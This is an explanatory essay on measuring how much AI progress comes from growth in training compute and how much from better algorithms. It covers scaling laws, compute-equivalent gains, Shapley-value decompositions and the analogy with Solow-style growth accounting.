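# How much of AI progress comes from more compute and how much from better algorithms

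## What is being divided: capability, compute and algorithms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since the early 2010s, and researchers usually point to two kinds of cause. Developers now use far more computation to train and run their systems, and they have found methods and data that get more out of each unit of computation. A small literature tries to measure how much each has contributed. It covers image classifiers, game-playing programs and above all large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. The published estimates disagree, sometimes by an order of magnitude. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a fair amount arises because researchers use the same term for different quantities, so the terms need careful definition.

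### Training compute and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For language models two numbers give a good estimate: N, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D, the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, got there by counting. For each token the model multiplies roughly once by every parameter and adds the result to a sum, which makes about 2N operations. Training then needs a backward pass, which computes how each parameter ought to change and costs about 4N more. That is 6N per token, and over the whole run

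C ≈ 6ND.

GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so it comes out at about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The usual measure of a model during training is its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. Lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of each of parameters, data and compute, provided the other factors do not limit it. The exponents are small. Theirs for compute is 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

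Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a version with separate terms for size and data:

L = L∞ + a/N^α + b/D^β

L∞ is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of language itself. The second term is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. The results implied that developers were building their models too big and training them on too little text. To check this, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored higher on a large range of tasks. The gain came from dividing compute differently between model and data, which this literature counts as an algorithmic gain.

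### A better method as a compute multiplier

Because loss falls smoothly with compute, any improvement in loss can be converted into the extra compute the old method would need to match it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) provides the constants for this conversion. It redid the original fit, which did not match its own data because the fitting program had stopped too early, and got L∞ = 1.8172, a = 482.01, α = 0.3478, b = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. These constants give a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Closing that small gap by enlarging Gopher's model and dataset in their old proportion would take about 2.3 times Gopher's compute. Enlarging only the model, which was closer to what the field was doing then, would take nearly eight times Gopher's compute.

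These figures are rough because both models lie well beyond most of the runs used to fit the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the new rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time.

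Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned this kind of translation into a general unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C under the old method.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C plus the new method.
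3. Estimate C′, the compute with which the old method would match the second result.
4. The gain is C′/C.

If the old method needs five times as much compute to match the new one's performance, the gain is 5. The definition requires compute-optimal training for both methods, because almost any change can look like an improvement over a baseline with a poor balance of model size and training data.

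Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results, so many of their figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. The gain on those benchmarks is therefore above 20. But a calculator helps much less with other tasks, while more training compute tends to help with nearly all of them, so a gain of 20 on one benchmark may not be equivalent to 20 times the compute overall.

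Effective compute puts the two factors together:

E = A × C

Here C is physical training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference date or method, for which A = 1. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) is an early example of multiplying the two. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. Over the same years, the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, fell 25-fold. Multiplying these gives 7.5 million, the paper's estimate of how many times more compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to reach the capabilities of 2018 through scaling alone. The estimate is speculative, as the paper says, because the 25 comes from image classification and the 300,000 from the largest runs in any field. Using a single A also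 assumes that a method multiplies efficiency by the same amount at every scale, which fails if, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues, the most important gains grow with compute.

### What goes under each heading

"Algorithms" is used broadly here. It covers the architecture of the network, the optimiser that adjusts the parameters, the choice and cleaning of the training data, and the rest of the training method. Anything that lowers the compute needed for the same result counts towards A, whether or not people would call it an algorithm. For this reason, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay for the research organisation Epoch AI. He suspects that most of this progress came from better data.

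Studies differ on whether to include post-training, the further training and prompting that come after the main run. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues exclude it, while Davidson and colleagues measure only post-training.

Distillation also makes it harder to separate the contributions of compute and algorithms. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model gains most of the larger one's capabilities with much less compute. DistilBERT, an early case that Ho cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its compute. Training-compute figures usually cover only the small model, so the larger model's contribution is counted as an efficiency gain in the small one.

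Most studies count only training compute and leave out inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while answering. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations per token at inference, and one that reasons at length produces many tokens. Developers can trade training compute against inference compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the Chinchilla rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, is optimal only for minimizing loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use will train a smaller model on many more tokens per parameter because it is cheaper to run, even though this looks wasteful when only training compute is counted.

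It seems reasonable to count some techniques as either better methods or more computation. Davidson and colleagues credit chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to work step by step, with a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. It needs no extra training compute but uses about ten times the inference compute.

Another category is experiments, the trial runs developers use to find out what works. Hernandez and Brown count only the final run, so the compute used to discover a method is not counted as compute.

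Mixing these categories can make estimates appear to agree or disagree when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates, in which the compute or cost needed for a given result halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two concern training and the third concerns inference, so the third does not confirm the other two, despite its similar halving time. The essay attributes most of the inference gain to distillation.

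### Choosing a yardstick for capability

Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.3% below Gopher's. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, was 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher's. Either figure could be used as the size of the improvement, depending on what one wants to know.

Accuracy has the obvious defect of stopping at 100%. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both gains are five points. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p) for a score p, fix this. The first gain is about 6.3 on that scale and the second is about 0.7.

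When capability is measured against a fixed threshold, the share of progress credited to algorithms depends on how hard that threshold is. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that early models can reach an easy threshold by adding compute, which makes algorithms look minor, but might need absurd amounts of compute to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain almost everything.

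Single benchmarks also wear out within a few years, sometimes months. The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to get round this by joining many of them into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a single capability K, each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s, and

score = σ(s(K − d)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The log-odds of the score are then simply s(K − d), a straight line in capability. By fitting 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks together, they could compare models that have no benchmark in common.

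That fit does not use compute data. Judging by three families of Meta's LLaMA models, capability nevertheless rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, by about 0.39 units for each tenfold increase. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart.

A single capability index cannot show where a model is strong or weak, as the index's designers admit. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the published index (which uses a different numerical scale). On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Any estimate of how much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms depends on the mix of skills the index measures.

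### Three questions under one name

The share of progress that came from algorithms can mean their share of the growth in effective compute. Effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, so each factor's share is calculated from logarithms. In Hernandez and Brown's figures, compute grew by a factor of 300,000 (natural logarithm 12.6) and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 25 (natural logarithm 3.2), so compute accounts for about 80% of the growth and algorithms for about 20%.

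The question may instead be about the improvement from one model to another. Gopher and Chinchilla had the same compute budget, so all of the improvement between them came from algorithms. Usually both factors change at once, and we need a rule for dividing their joint effect. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023, attribute more of the improvement to compute than to algorithms.

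A statistician may instead want to know what accounts for the differences among many models. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the now standard architecture, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, in much the same way. Scale explains nearly all the variation in these models' losses because the algorithms barely varied. The same thing can happen in a survey of released models, where it is harder to notice. If most developers use similar methods at any one date, compute will explain most of the differences between their models, even if new methods drove most of the change from year to year.

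### Frontier and catch-up progress

Frontier progress is a rise in the best capability any model has reached, while catch-up progress is a fall in the compute needed for something an earlier model could already do. Hernandez and Brown measured catch-up progress. They found that by 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than in 2012. They thought this probably understated algorithmic progress, because it leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible. They gave the example of Go, where scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing method, to the level of DeepMind's AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more. Catch-up measurements would not include that saving.

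Catch-up progress can also be faster than progress at the frontier. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a level that some larger model has already reached, but it does not by itself give the leading developer a better model for the same compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models of 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least training compute. The required compute fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages, compared with about 3 a year in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' older data. Its forecast for the following year is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. That interval is so wide that it is hard to use for planning, but its middle is far above the older figure.

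### What depends on the split

If compute stopped growing, capability would rise only through gains in A. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has risen by 0.55 units a year and would still rise by about 0.3 (range 0.1 to 0.5) with training compute held fixed. That range runs from about a fifth of the current pace to nearly all of it. The estimate also assumes that better methods would keep arriving, and keep their value, without larger runs to develop and exploit them. How capability responds to inputs also matters for safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach, which relies on there being no large jumps in general capability while inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually.

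A government cap on the FLOP used in a training run becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, the same cap allows nine times the effective compute after two years and 27 times after three. Post-training is even harder to limit this way, since Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. The cap would be more restrictive if the best methods help only in very large runs.

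How fast followers catch up depends on the same rate. At 3 times a year, the compute needed to train a given capability falls tenfold in about two years. At 16 times a year this takes ten months, and at 60 times a year it takes less than seven.

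## Dividing a joint effect: counterfactuals and Shapley values

When both compute and methods change between an old model and a new one, researchers observe only two combinations, old methods with old compute and new methods with new compute. To say how much each change contributed, they also need to know how models with only one of the changes would have performed, and in most cases nobody has trained those models.

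### Four states and an interaction

An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose reducible loss, the part of the loss above the floor L∞, equals (A × C)^−0.1. Over some period compute C grows 1,000,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency A grows 10,000-fold. The numbers are round but not absurd. In Ho and colleagues' rough picture of language models between 2014 and 2023, compute grew about a million-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 22,000-fold. If loss starts at 1, there are four possible states:

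| | Old algorithms | New algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 1 | 0.398 |
| New compute | 0.251 | 0.1 |

Loss fell by 0.9 in all. Compute alone would have lowered it by 0.749 and algorithms alone by 0.602, which adds up to 1.351, half as much again as the fall that took place. The discrepancy is the interaction:

interaction = joint gain − gain from compute alone − gain from algorithms alone = 0.9 − 0.749 − 0.602 = −0.451

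It is negative because each change cuts the loss by a fixed proportion, so whichever comes second has a smaller loss to reduce and appears to contribute less. If compute comes first, it takes the loss from 1 to 0.251 and accounts for 83% of the improvement. If algorithms come first, compute only takes the loss from 0.398 to 0.1 and accounts for 33%. The difference comes entirely from the order, since both calculations use the same formula and the same four numbers, with no measurement error. We can't take the order from history, because compute and algorithms improved side by side for years.

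The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over the two orders. Write v(C) for the gain from compute alone, v(A) for the gain from algorithms alone and v(A,C) for the joint gain. Then

compute's part = ½ v(C) + ½ [v(A,C) − v(A)]

Compute's Shapley value is (0.749 + 0.298)/2 = 0.523, or 58% of the improvement, and algorithms get the other 42%. This equals v(C) plus half the interaction, so with two factors the rule gives each factor the effect it would have had alone and splits the interaction equally.

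An equal split is a choice, and it can look odd. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, work through the function

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₂X₃

in which X₃ does nothing unless X₂ is present. The Shapley value gives X₃ half of the term β₃X₂X₃, and X₂ gets the other half on top of its own β₂X₂. If X₂ is compute and X₃ is a method that works only in very large runs, the method receives half the credit for a gain that would vanish without the compute. The gain would vanish without the method too, so halves are defensible, but nothing in the data requires them.

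### The general rule and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. With n factors there are n! orders in which to add them, and factor i receives

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(factors before i, together with i) − v(factors before i)]

where the sum runs over all the orders. Many orders put the same set of factors ahead of i, so the formula is often grouped by sets:

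φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every set of factors that leaves out i, |S| is the number of factors in it, and the weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly those factors come before i. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with three players who earn 25 together. The first player adds 7 to the total in four of the six orders and 2 in the other two, so it receives the average, 32/6, or about 5.3. The other two receive about 8.3 and 11.3.

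What recommends this average over others is a theorem. Shapley proved that it is the only rule with all of these properties:

- Efficiency: the parts add up to the whole joint gain, so no interaction is left over.
- Symmetry: two factors that add the same amount to every set of other factors receive the same credit.
- Null player: a factor that never changes the outcome receives nothing.
- Additivity (also called linearity): if the outcome is the sum of two outcomes, each factor's credit is the sum of its credits in the two. For example, the credits for the average loss on two texts are the averages of the credits for each text. This holds for the amounts, though in general it fails for the percentages.

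Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024) write in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* that statisticians have rediscovered the same average many times under many names, often without reference to Shapley. The usual practical complaint is that it takes too much computation, because the number of sets doubles with each added factor. This hardly matters in studies of AI progress, which have two to four factors.

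### What the choice of scale does

The theorem takes v as given, so the researcher has to choose whether to measure the gain in loss, accuracy or something else, and the split between compute and algorithms changes with that choice. The table below applies the same million-fold and 10,000-fold changes to five measures. The accuracy figures assume an imaginary benchmark on which the log-odds of the score rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, as the score goes from 1% to 90%.

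| Measure | Compute's share if added first | If added last | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 83% | 33% | 58% |
| Logarithm of reducible loss | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy, from 1% to 90% | 41% | 86% | 64% |
| Log-odds of accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Effective compute, A × C | 0.01% | over 99.99% | 50% |

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the interaction disappears and the order no longer matters. Compute contributed six factors of ten and algorithms contributed four, so their shares are 60% and 40%.

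The interaction between compute and algorithms is positive when the measure is raw accuracy. A model that starts near the bottom of the S-shaped curve gains little from either change alone (compute would take it to 37%, algorithms to 13%) and a great deal from the two together. For the same models, the two changes together reduce loss by less than the sum of their separate reductions.

As the last row shows, when the multipliers are large and the outcome is the plain product A × C, nearly all of the outcome depends on having both factors, so the Shapley value splits it almost evenly. This would still be true if compute had grown a billion-fold. The division reflects how much each factor grew only if we take logarithms first.

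The best scale depends partly on its use. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, divide up log-odds because benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. They argue that dividing up the raw score would treat that curve as a straight line and bias the result. This is a good reason for using log-odds to describe how training works. But a customer who wants to know why a system now completes 90% of a set of tasks may care about the percentage itself, and the shape of the curve is then part of the explanation.

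The choice of scale may make little difference in practice. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated Shapley shares for image classifiers in both accuracy and log-odds, and each share differed by less than three percentage points between the two. The classifiers' scores ranged from about 63% to 91%, where the S-curve is only moderately bent. The choice could matter more on a benchmark where early models score close to zero. Ho and colleagues divide up perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so their shares are not on the same scale as those for image classifiers.

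### Interactions that logarithms do not remove

The 60% in the table depends on A being the same at every scale. If a better method helps more in larger runs, compute and algorithms interact in training itself, and the order in which they are counted matters even in logarithms. Suppose the new algorithms are worth a factor of 10,000 at the new level of compute but only a factor of 10 at the old one. In logarithms, compute's share is still 60% if it is counted first. If it is counted last, its share is 90%, because at the old level of compute the new algorithms contribute only one of the ten factors of ten in the total gain. The Shapley share is the average of the two, 75%.

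*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives extrapolated evidence that most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes of this kind: the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and the rebalancing of model size and data associated with Chinchilla.

Researchers occasionally test what new methods would have done with old compute by training a model. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how Andrej Karpathy, in 2022, applied modern training techniques to a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. This cut its error rate by more than half with no extra compute or data. But a miniature Vision Transformer, a recent architecture for images, performed poorly when he gave it the same compute as the old network. The value of "new algorithms at old compute" evidently depends on which new algorithms are used, and a fair test would presumably let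 the researcher choose ones that suit a small run.

Most studies can't train every missing model, so they fit a formula to existing models and use it to predict the rest. These predictions may be for models far from anything in the data. For instance, Ho and colleagues say they never directly observe an efficiency gain as large as 22,000, or even 10,000, in their dataset. The Shapley average gives such a prediction the same weight as the values for models closer to what developers built.

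### Splitting one factor into two

Even with the scale settled, the shares depend on how many factors there are. Suppose the million-fold growth in compute consists of thousand-fold growth in both parameters and training tokens, and we treat these as separate factors. The factors can now be added in six orders instead of two. Algorithms come first in a third of these orders, between parameters and data in a third, and last in a third. Algorithms' share of the fall in loss drops from 42% to 39%, and compute's share, now split between parameters and data, rises from 58% to 61%. Dividing compute into ever smaller factors while keeping algorithms as a single factor would raise compute's combined share to about 64%.

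Three points may not matter much, but the effect can be larger. In the last row of the table above, where the outcome is A × C, splitting compute into two factors raises its total share from a half to two-thirds, because all three factors are now indispensable and each gets a third.

Published studies divide progress among different factors. Erdil and Besiroglu use three factors: algorithms, compute and data. Ho and colleagues use four, which are the numbers of parameters and tokens and how efficiently models use each. This makes their percentages hard to compare directly, and images and language may also differ.

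Guillermo Owen's 1977 extension of Shapley's rule to players who belong to groups addresses this problem. Applied here, it would first divide the gain between compute and algorithms and then divide compute's part between parameters and data. Compute would keep its 58% however finely its part was divided. Audoly and colleagues recommend grouping mainly because it saves calculation, but this stability is more useful for the present question. Researchers still have to justify the groups. Training data, for example, is hard to assign to one group because more data means more compute, while better data usually counts as an algorithmic gain.

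### Relatives in economics and energy accounting

Economists who study inequality and poverty faced the same problem earlier. Shorrocks (2013) built a general framework for them on the Shapley value in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*. The outcome might be the Gini coefficient, a measure of how unequally incomes are spread, and the factors might be wages, capital income and taxes. Each factor's contribution is again the average effect of removing it, over all orders of removal. Economists have since used the method to study wealth, disability insurance and the volatility of firms' output, according to Audoly and colleagues, who recommend it for any outcome that depends non-linearly on its inputs.

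Energy analysts often prefer the logarithmic-mean Divisia index. They start from a product, for example energy use = economic activity × energy per unit of activity, and want to know how much of the change in energy use came from each term. If the outcome goes from Y₀ to Y₁ while one factor goes from x₀ to x₁, that factor's contribution is

[(Y₁ − Y₀) / (ln Y₁ − ln Y₀)] × ln(x₁/x₀)

The first part, the logarithmic mean of the two outcomes, converts logarithmic growth back into the original units. In the worked example, the factors of the loss are C^−0.1 and A^−0.1. The logarithmic mean is 0.9/2.303 = 0.391, and the logarithm of compute's factor is −1.382. Multiplying the two shows that compute lowered the loss by 0.54. Algorithms lowered it by 0.36. These contributions add up to exactly 0.9, with shares of 60% for compute and 40% for algorithms.

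This method is attractive for studies of AI progress because its shares don't depend on the order of the factors, and splitting compute into parameters and data leaves the total for compute unchanged. But it requires the outcome to be a product of its factors. A scaling law with separate penalties for model size and data is a sum of two products, so an analyst would have to apply the method to each penalty separately. The method also can't represent an algorithm whose value depends on scale, unless the analyst adds a factor for that dependence and decides how to credit it.

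### Shares of a change and shares of R²

So far the thing to divide has been the improvement from one state to another. Some studies apply the Shapley value to R², the fraction of the variation among many models that a regression accounts for. With compute and release year as the two factors, the formula becomes

compute's part = ½ R²(compute) + ½ [R²(compute and year) − R²(year)]

where R²(year) comes from a regression that uses only the year, and so on. It is the same average over orders, applied to differences among models.

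Suppose three developers each train one model in one year, using 10²⁰, 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and each train another the next year with ten times as much compute. Better algorithms also make everyone's training ten times as efficient in the second year, and capability is the logarithm of effective compute. The best model's effective compute rises a hundredfold, and compute and algorithms each contribute half of the resulting gain in capability. In a regression over all six models, however, compute accounts for 91% of R² and the year for only 9%, because compute varies a million-fold within each year.

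In Mertens and colleagues' Shapley decomposition of R² across 809 language models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and almost half of the variation stays in the residual. Because the 32% describes variation across models, it would be a mistake to quote it as compute's share of progress. When they compare the best model of their first period (Llama 2 70B) with the best of their last (GPT-4.5), compute contributes 2.9 units of log-odds, more than the entire gain of 2.5. A model-specific term of −1.3 offsets both this excess and the smaller positive contributions from shared and company-specific methods.

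R² is also hard to divide. Even when a regression simply adds up the effects of its factors, its R² is not the sum of a separate contribution from each factor unless the factors are uncorrelated. Bell and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data in which the first two of three features overlap. The second feature reaches an R² of 0.69 by itself but adds only 0.11 once the first is in the regression. The third has almost no true effect, and adding it to the other two leaves R² unchanged, yet its Shapley value is −0.14. This is because a regression on the third feature alone predicts new data worse than a constant guess, and the Shapley average includes that regression.

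Compute and release date are correlated in this way, since later models tend to be larger. In an extreme case, date has no effect, compute explains every difference in capability, and the correlation between compute and date is 0.8. A regression on date alone then has an R² of 0.64, because date is a proxy for compute. The Shapley shares are 68% for compute and 32% for date, even though date has no effect. The null-player axiom does not prevent this. As *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) explains, under a common definition of predictive value a feature gets zero only if it is independent of both the outcome and all the other features.

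Fitting a formula first and then dividing a change between two models avoids this fault, because a date with an estimated effect of zero would get no credit. But the correlation still makes the formula harder to fit. Ho and colleagues warn that algorithmic improvements and larger scale arrived together in their data, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Averaging over orders can't supply the information missing from the regression.

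### Does an average over orders answer a causal question?

One objection to the whole procedure is that an average of two orders doesn't correspond to any experiment. In the worked example, if compute had stayed at its starting level while algorithms improved, the world would have missed 33% of the improvement. If algorithms had stayed at their starting level while compute grew, 83% of the improvement would still have happened. Each figure describes the result of a specific change, whereas compute's Shapley share of 58% is the average of the two.

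Critics of Shapley values in machine learning have made related points. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that using the method this way creates mathematical problems, and that fixing them introduces further complications, including a need for causal reasoning. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions the axioms, which Shapley designed for players in a cooperative game. It is unclear why the importance of a variable in a statistical model should depend on every possible submodel, or why importance should be additive when variables interact.

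Defenders can reply that the average is meant to divide credit, not to forecast. People want one number per factor, they want the numbers to add up to 100%, and they have no reason to put either factor first. The theorem shows that only the average meets these conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu use it for this reason, to keep the arbitrary order of substitution from deciding the result. Applied researchers often choose one order instead and mention it only in passing, which is surely worse.

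The reply works for a description of the past if there is no reason to prefer an order, but there may be one. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes a version of the rule that uses causal knowledge to put causes before their effects, instead of counting all orders equally. If larger computers let researchers run the experiments that uncovered the new methods, compute should come first, and its share in the worked example is 83%. If investors paid for larger computers because methods had improved, algorithms should come first, and compute's share is 33%. Both accounts are probably true to some degree, so treating the factors symmetrically is a compromise between causal claims that few people have tested.

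With two factors, it takes almost no extra work to report the results for both orders beside the average. A reader who sees "58%, and between 33% and 83% depending on the order" can tell how much of the answer comes from the convention. Audoly and colleagues praise one economic study for a similar approach, which reports a single order in the main text and uses others as a check.

For a decision about the future, it seems better to ask the causal question of what would have happened if compute had stopped growing in a particular year. In the worked example, if compute had stopped growing at the halfway point, after a 1,000-fold increase, while algorithms still made their full 10,000-fold gain, the final loss would have been 0.2 instead of 0.1. About 11% of the total improvement would have been missing, compared with 33% if compute had never grown.

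It also requires an assumption about what algorithms would have done in the meantime, and this matters more. The fixed-compute estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lets methods improve at their usual pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes almost the opposite view. It forecasts the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI models complete with a given reliability, such as half the time, by the rule

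future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

The forecast uses OpenAI's models, for which the most data exist, and the company's own projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, which show growth slowing from about 2028. Under this rule, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, and stopping the growth of compute stops progress altogether, because algorithms do not improve independently of it.

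If algorithms improve only when compute grows, freezing compute at the start of the worked example would eliminate all of the improvement, rather than 33% of it. Frontier training compute has grown throughout the period these studies cover, so there is no past freeze that could show which assumption is closer to the truth.

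## Growth accounting in economics as a model for the exercise

Economists have long asked whether methods would keep improving if inputs stopped growing. Since the 1950s, they have used growth accounting to divide a country's economic growth between the inputs they can measure, mainly capital and labour, and everything else. Most studies of AI progress use a version of this procedure and run into several of the same problems.

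### Solow's residual

Robert Solow set out the standard method in 1957. He wrote a country's output Y as

Y = A · F(K, L)

where K is capital (machines, buildings and so on) and L is labour. The production function F gives the output those inputs would yield with the methods of some base year, and A is a multiplier for everything else. In growth rates this becomes

growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

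Here α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Nobody can observe α directly, so Solow took it from income statistics. If firms pay for each unit of an input the value of what one more unit would add to output, α equals capital's share of national income. Labour's elasticity is 1 − α because the method assumes constant returns, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output.

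We can now find the growth of A, the only remaining unknown, by subtraction. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, and capital earns 30% of national income and labour the other 70%. Capital contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points of growth and labour contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. The remaining 1.1 points are the Solow residual, which economists also call growth in total factor productivity.

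Solow attributed at least four-fifths of the growth in US output per hour worked between 1909 and 1949 to the residual. He called the residual "technical change", his shorthand for any shift in the production function.

*Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956) had reported a similar result a year earlier, over a longer period. Between 1869–78 and 1944–53, US output per head roughly quadrupled. Capital per head tripled, but hours worked per head fell by 6%, and labour has nearly three times the weight of capital in Abramovitz's index. Combined input per head therefore rose by only 14%, while output per unit of input rose to 3.5 times its starting level. In logarithms, the residual accounts for about 90% of the growth in output per head.

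Abramovitz wrote of a "complex of little understood forces" and called the importance of the residual "some sort of measure of our ignorance". He did not claim to have measured technology. A residual also contains the errors in every other number used to calculate it. If a statistician undercounts capital, the output from the missing capital counts as productivity.

*The Explanation of Productivity Change* (Jorgenson and Griliches, 1967) tests the hypothesis that total factor productivity would hardly grow if statisticians measured outputs and inputs accurately. Jorgenson and Griliches objected that calling the residual, the growth that measured inputs don't account for, "technical progress" does not explain it. One error they looked for was the assumption, made in most studies, that the services machines provide are proportional to the stock of machines. A factory that runs two shifts gets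 more from the same stock than a factory that runs one. They also wanted to weight each type of labour by its pay, so that a shift towards more skilled work would count as more labour.

In the example above, suppose capital services really grew by 5% a year and skill-adjusted labour by 1.5%. The inputs then contribute 2.55 points and the residual falls from 1.1 points to 0.45, although nothing in the economy itself has changed. Jorgenson and Griliches shrank the measured residual with corrections of this kind.

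They also followed Abramovitz in counting only "costless" advances in the residual, meaning those that take no scarce resources away from other uses. By that standard, an algorithm that took a company a year and a large computer to find would not be part of the residual, because it would be the product of inputs that the accountant had failed to count.

### The same calculation for AI

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress the way Solow estimated productivity, by taking the rise in capability and subtracting the part that extra training compute explains. The terms correspond roughly as follows.

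| Growth accounting | Studies of AI progress |
|---|---|
| Output | Capability, measured by loss or a benchmark index |
| Capital | Training compute |
| Total factor productivity | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Capital's share of income | Slope of capability against the logarithm of compute |

Labour has no counterpart in a single training run. Researchers affect capability by improving the algorithms, so their work belongs in a separate calculation of where A comes from.

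For example, in the earlier figures from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Growth of 4.5-fold is 0.65 of a tenfold increase, so compute accounts for 0.39 × 0.65 = 0.25 units a year. The remaining 0.30 units are the residual. At 0.39 units per tenfold increase, gaining 0.30 units from compute alone would take nearly six times as much compute, so algorithmic efficiency would be growing nearly sixfold a year.

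This result depends heavily on the slope. If a tenfold increase in compute were worth 0.6 units, compute would account for 0.39 units a year, the residual would be 0.16, and efficiency would be growing less than twofold a year. A steeper slope lowers the estimate of efficiency growth because it shrinks the residual and also makes each unit of the residual equivalent to a smaller increase in compute.

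AI researchers can estimate the slope by training several models with the same method and different amounts of compute. Economists can't rerun a country with twice the capital, so Solow had to rely on a theory about what firms pay for their inputs. But few developers publish families of frontier models trained this way, and a slope estimated from older or smaller models may not apply to frontier models.

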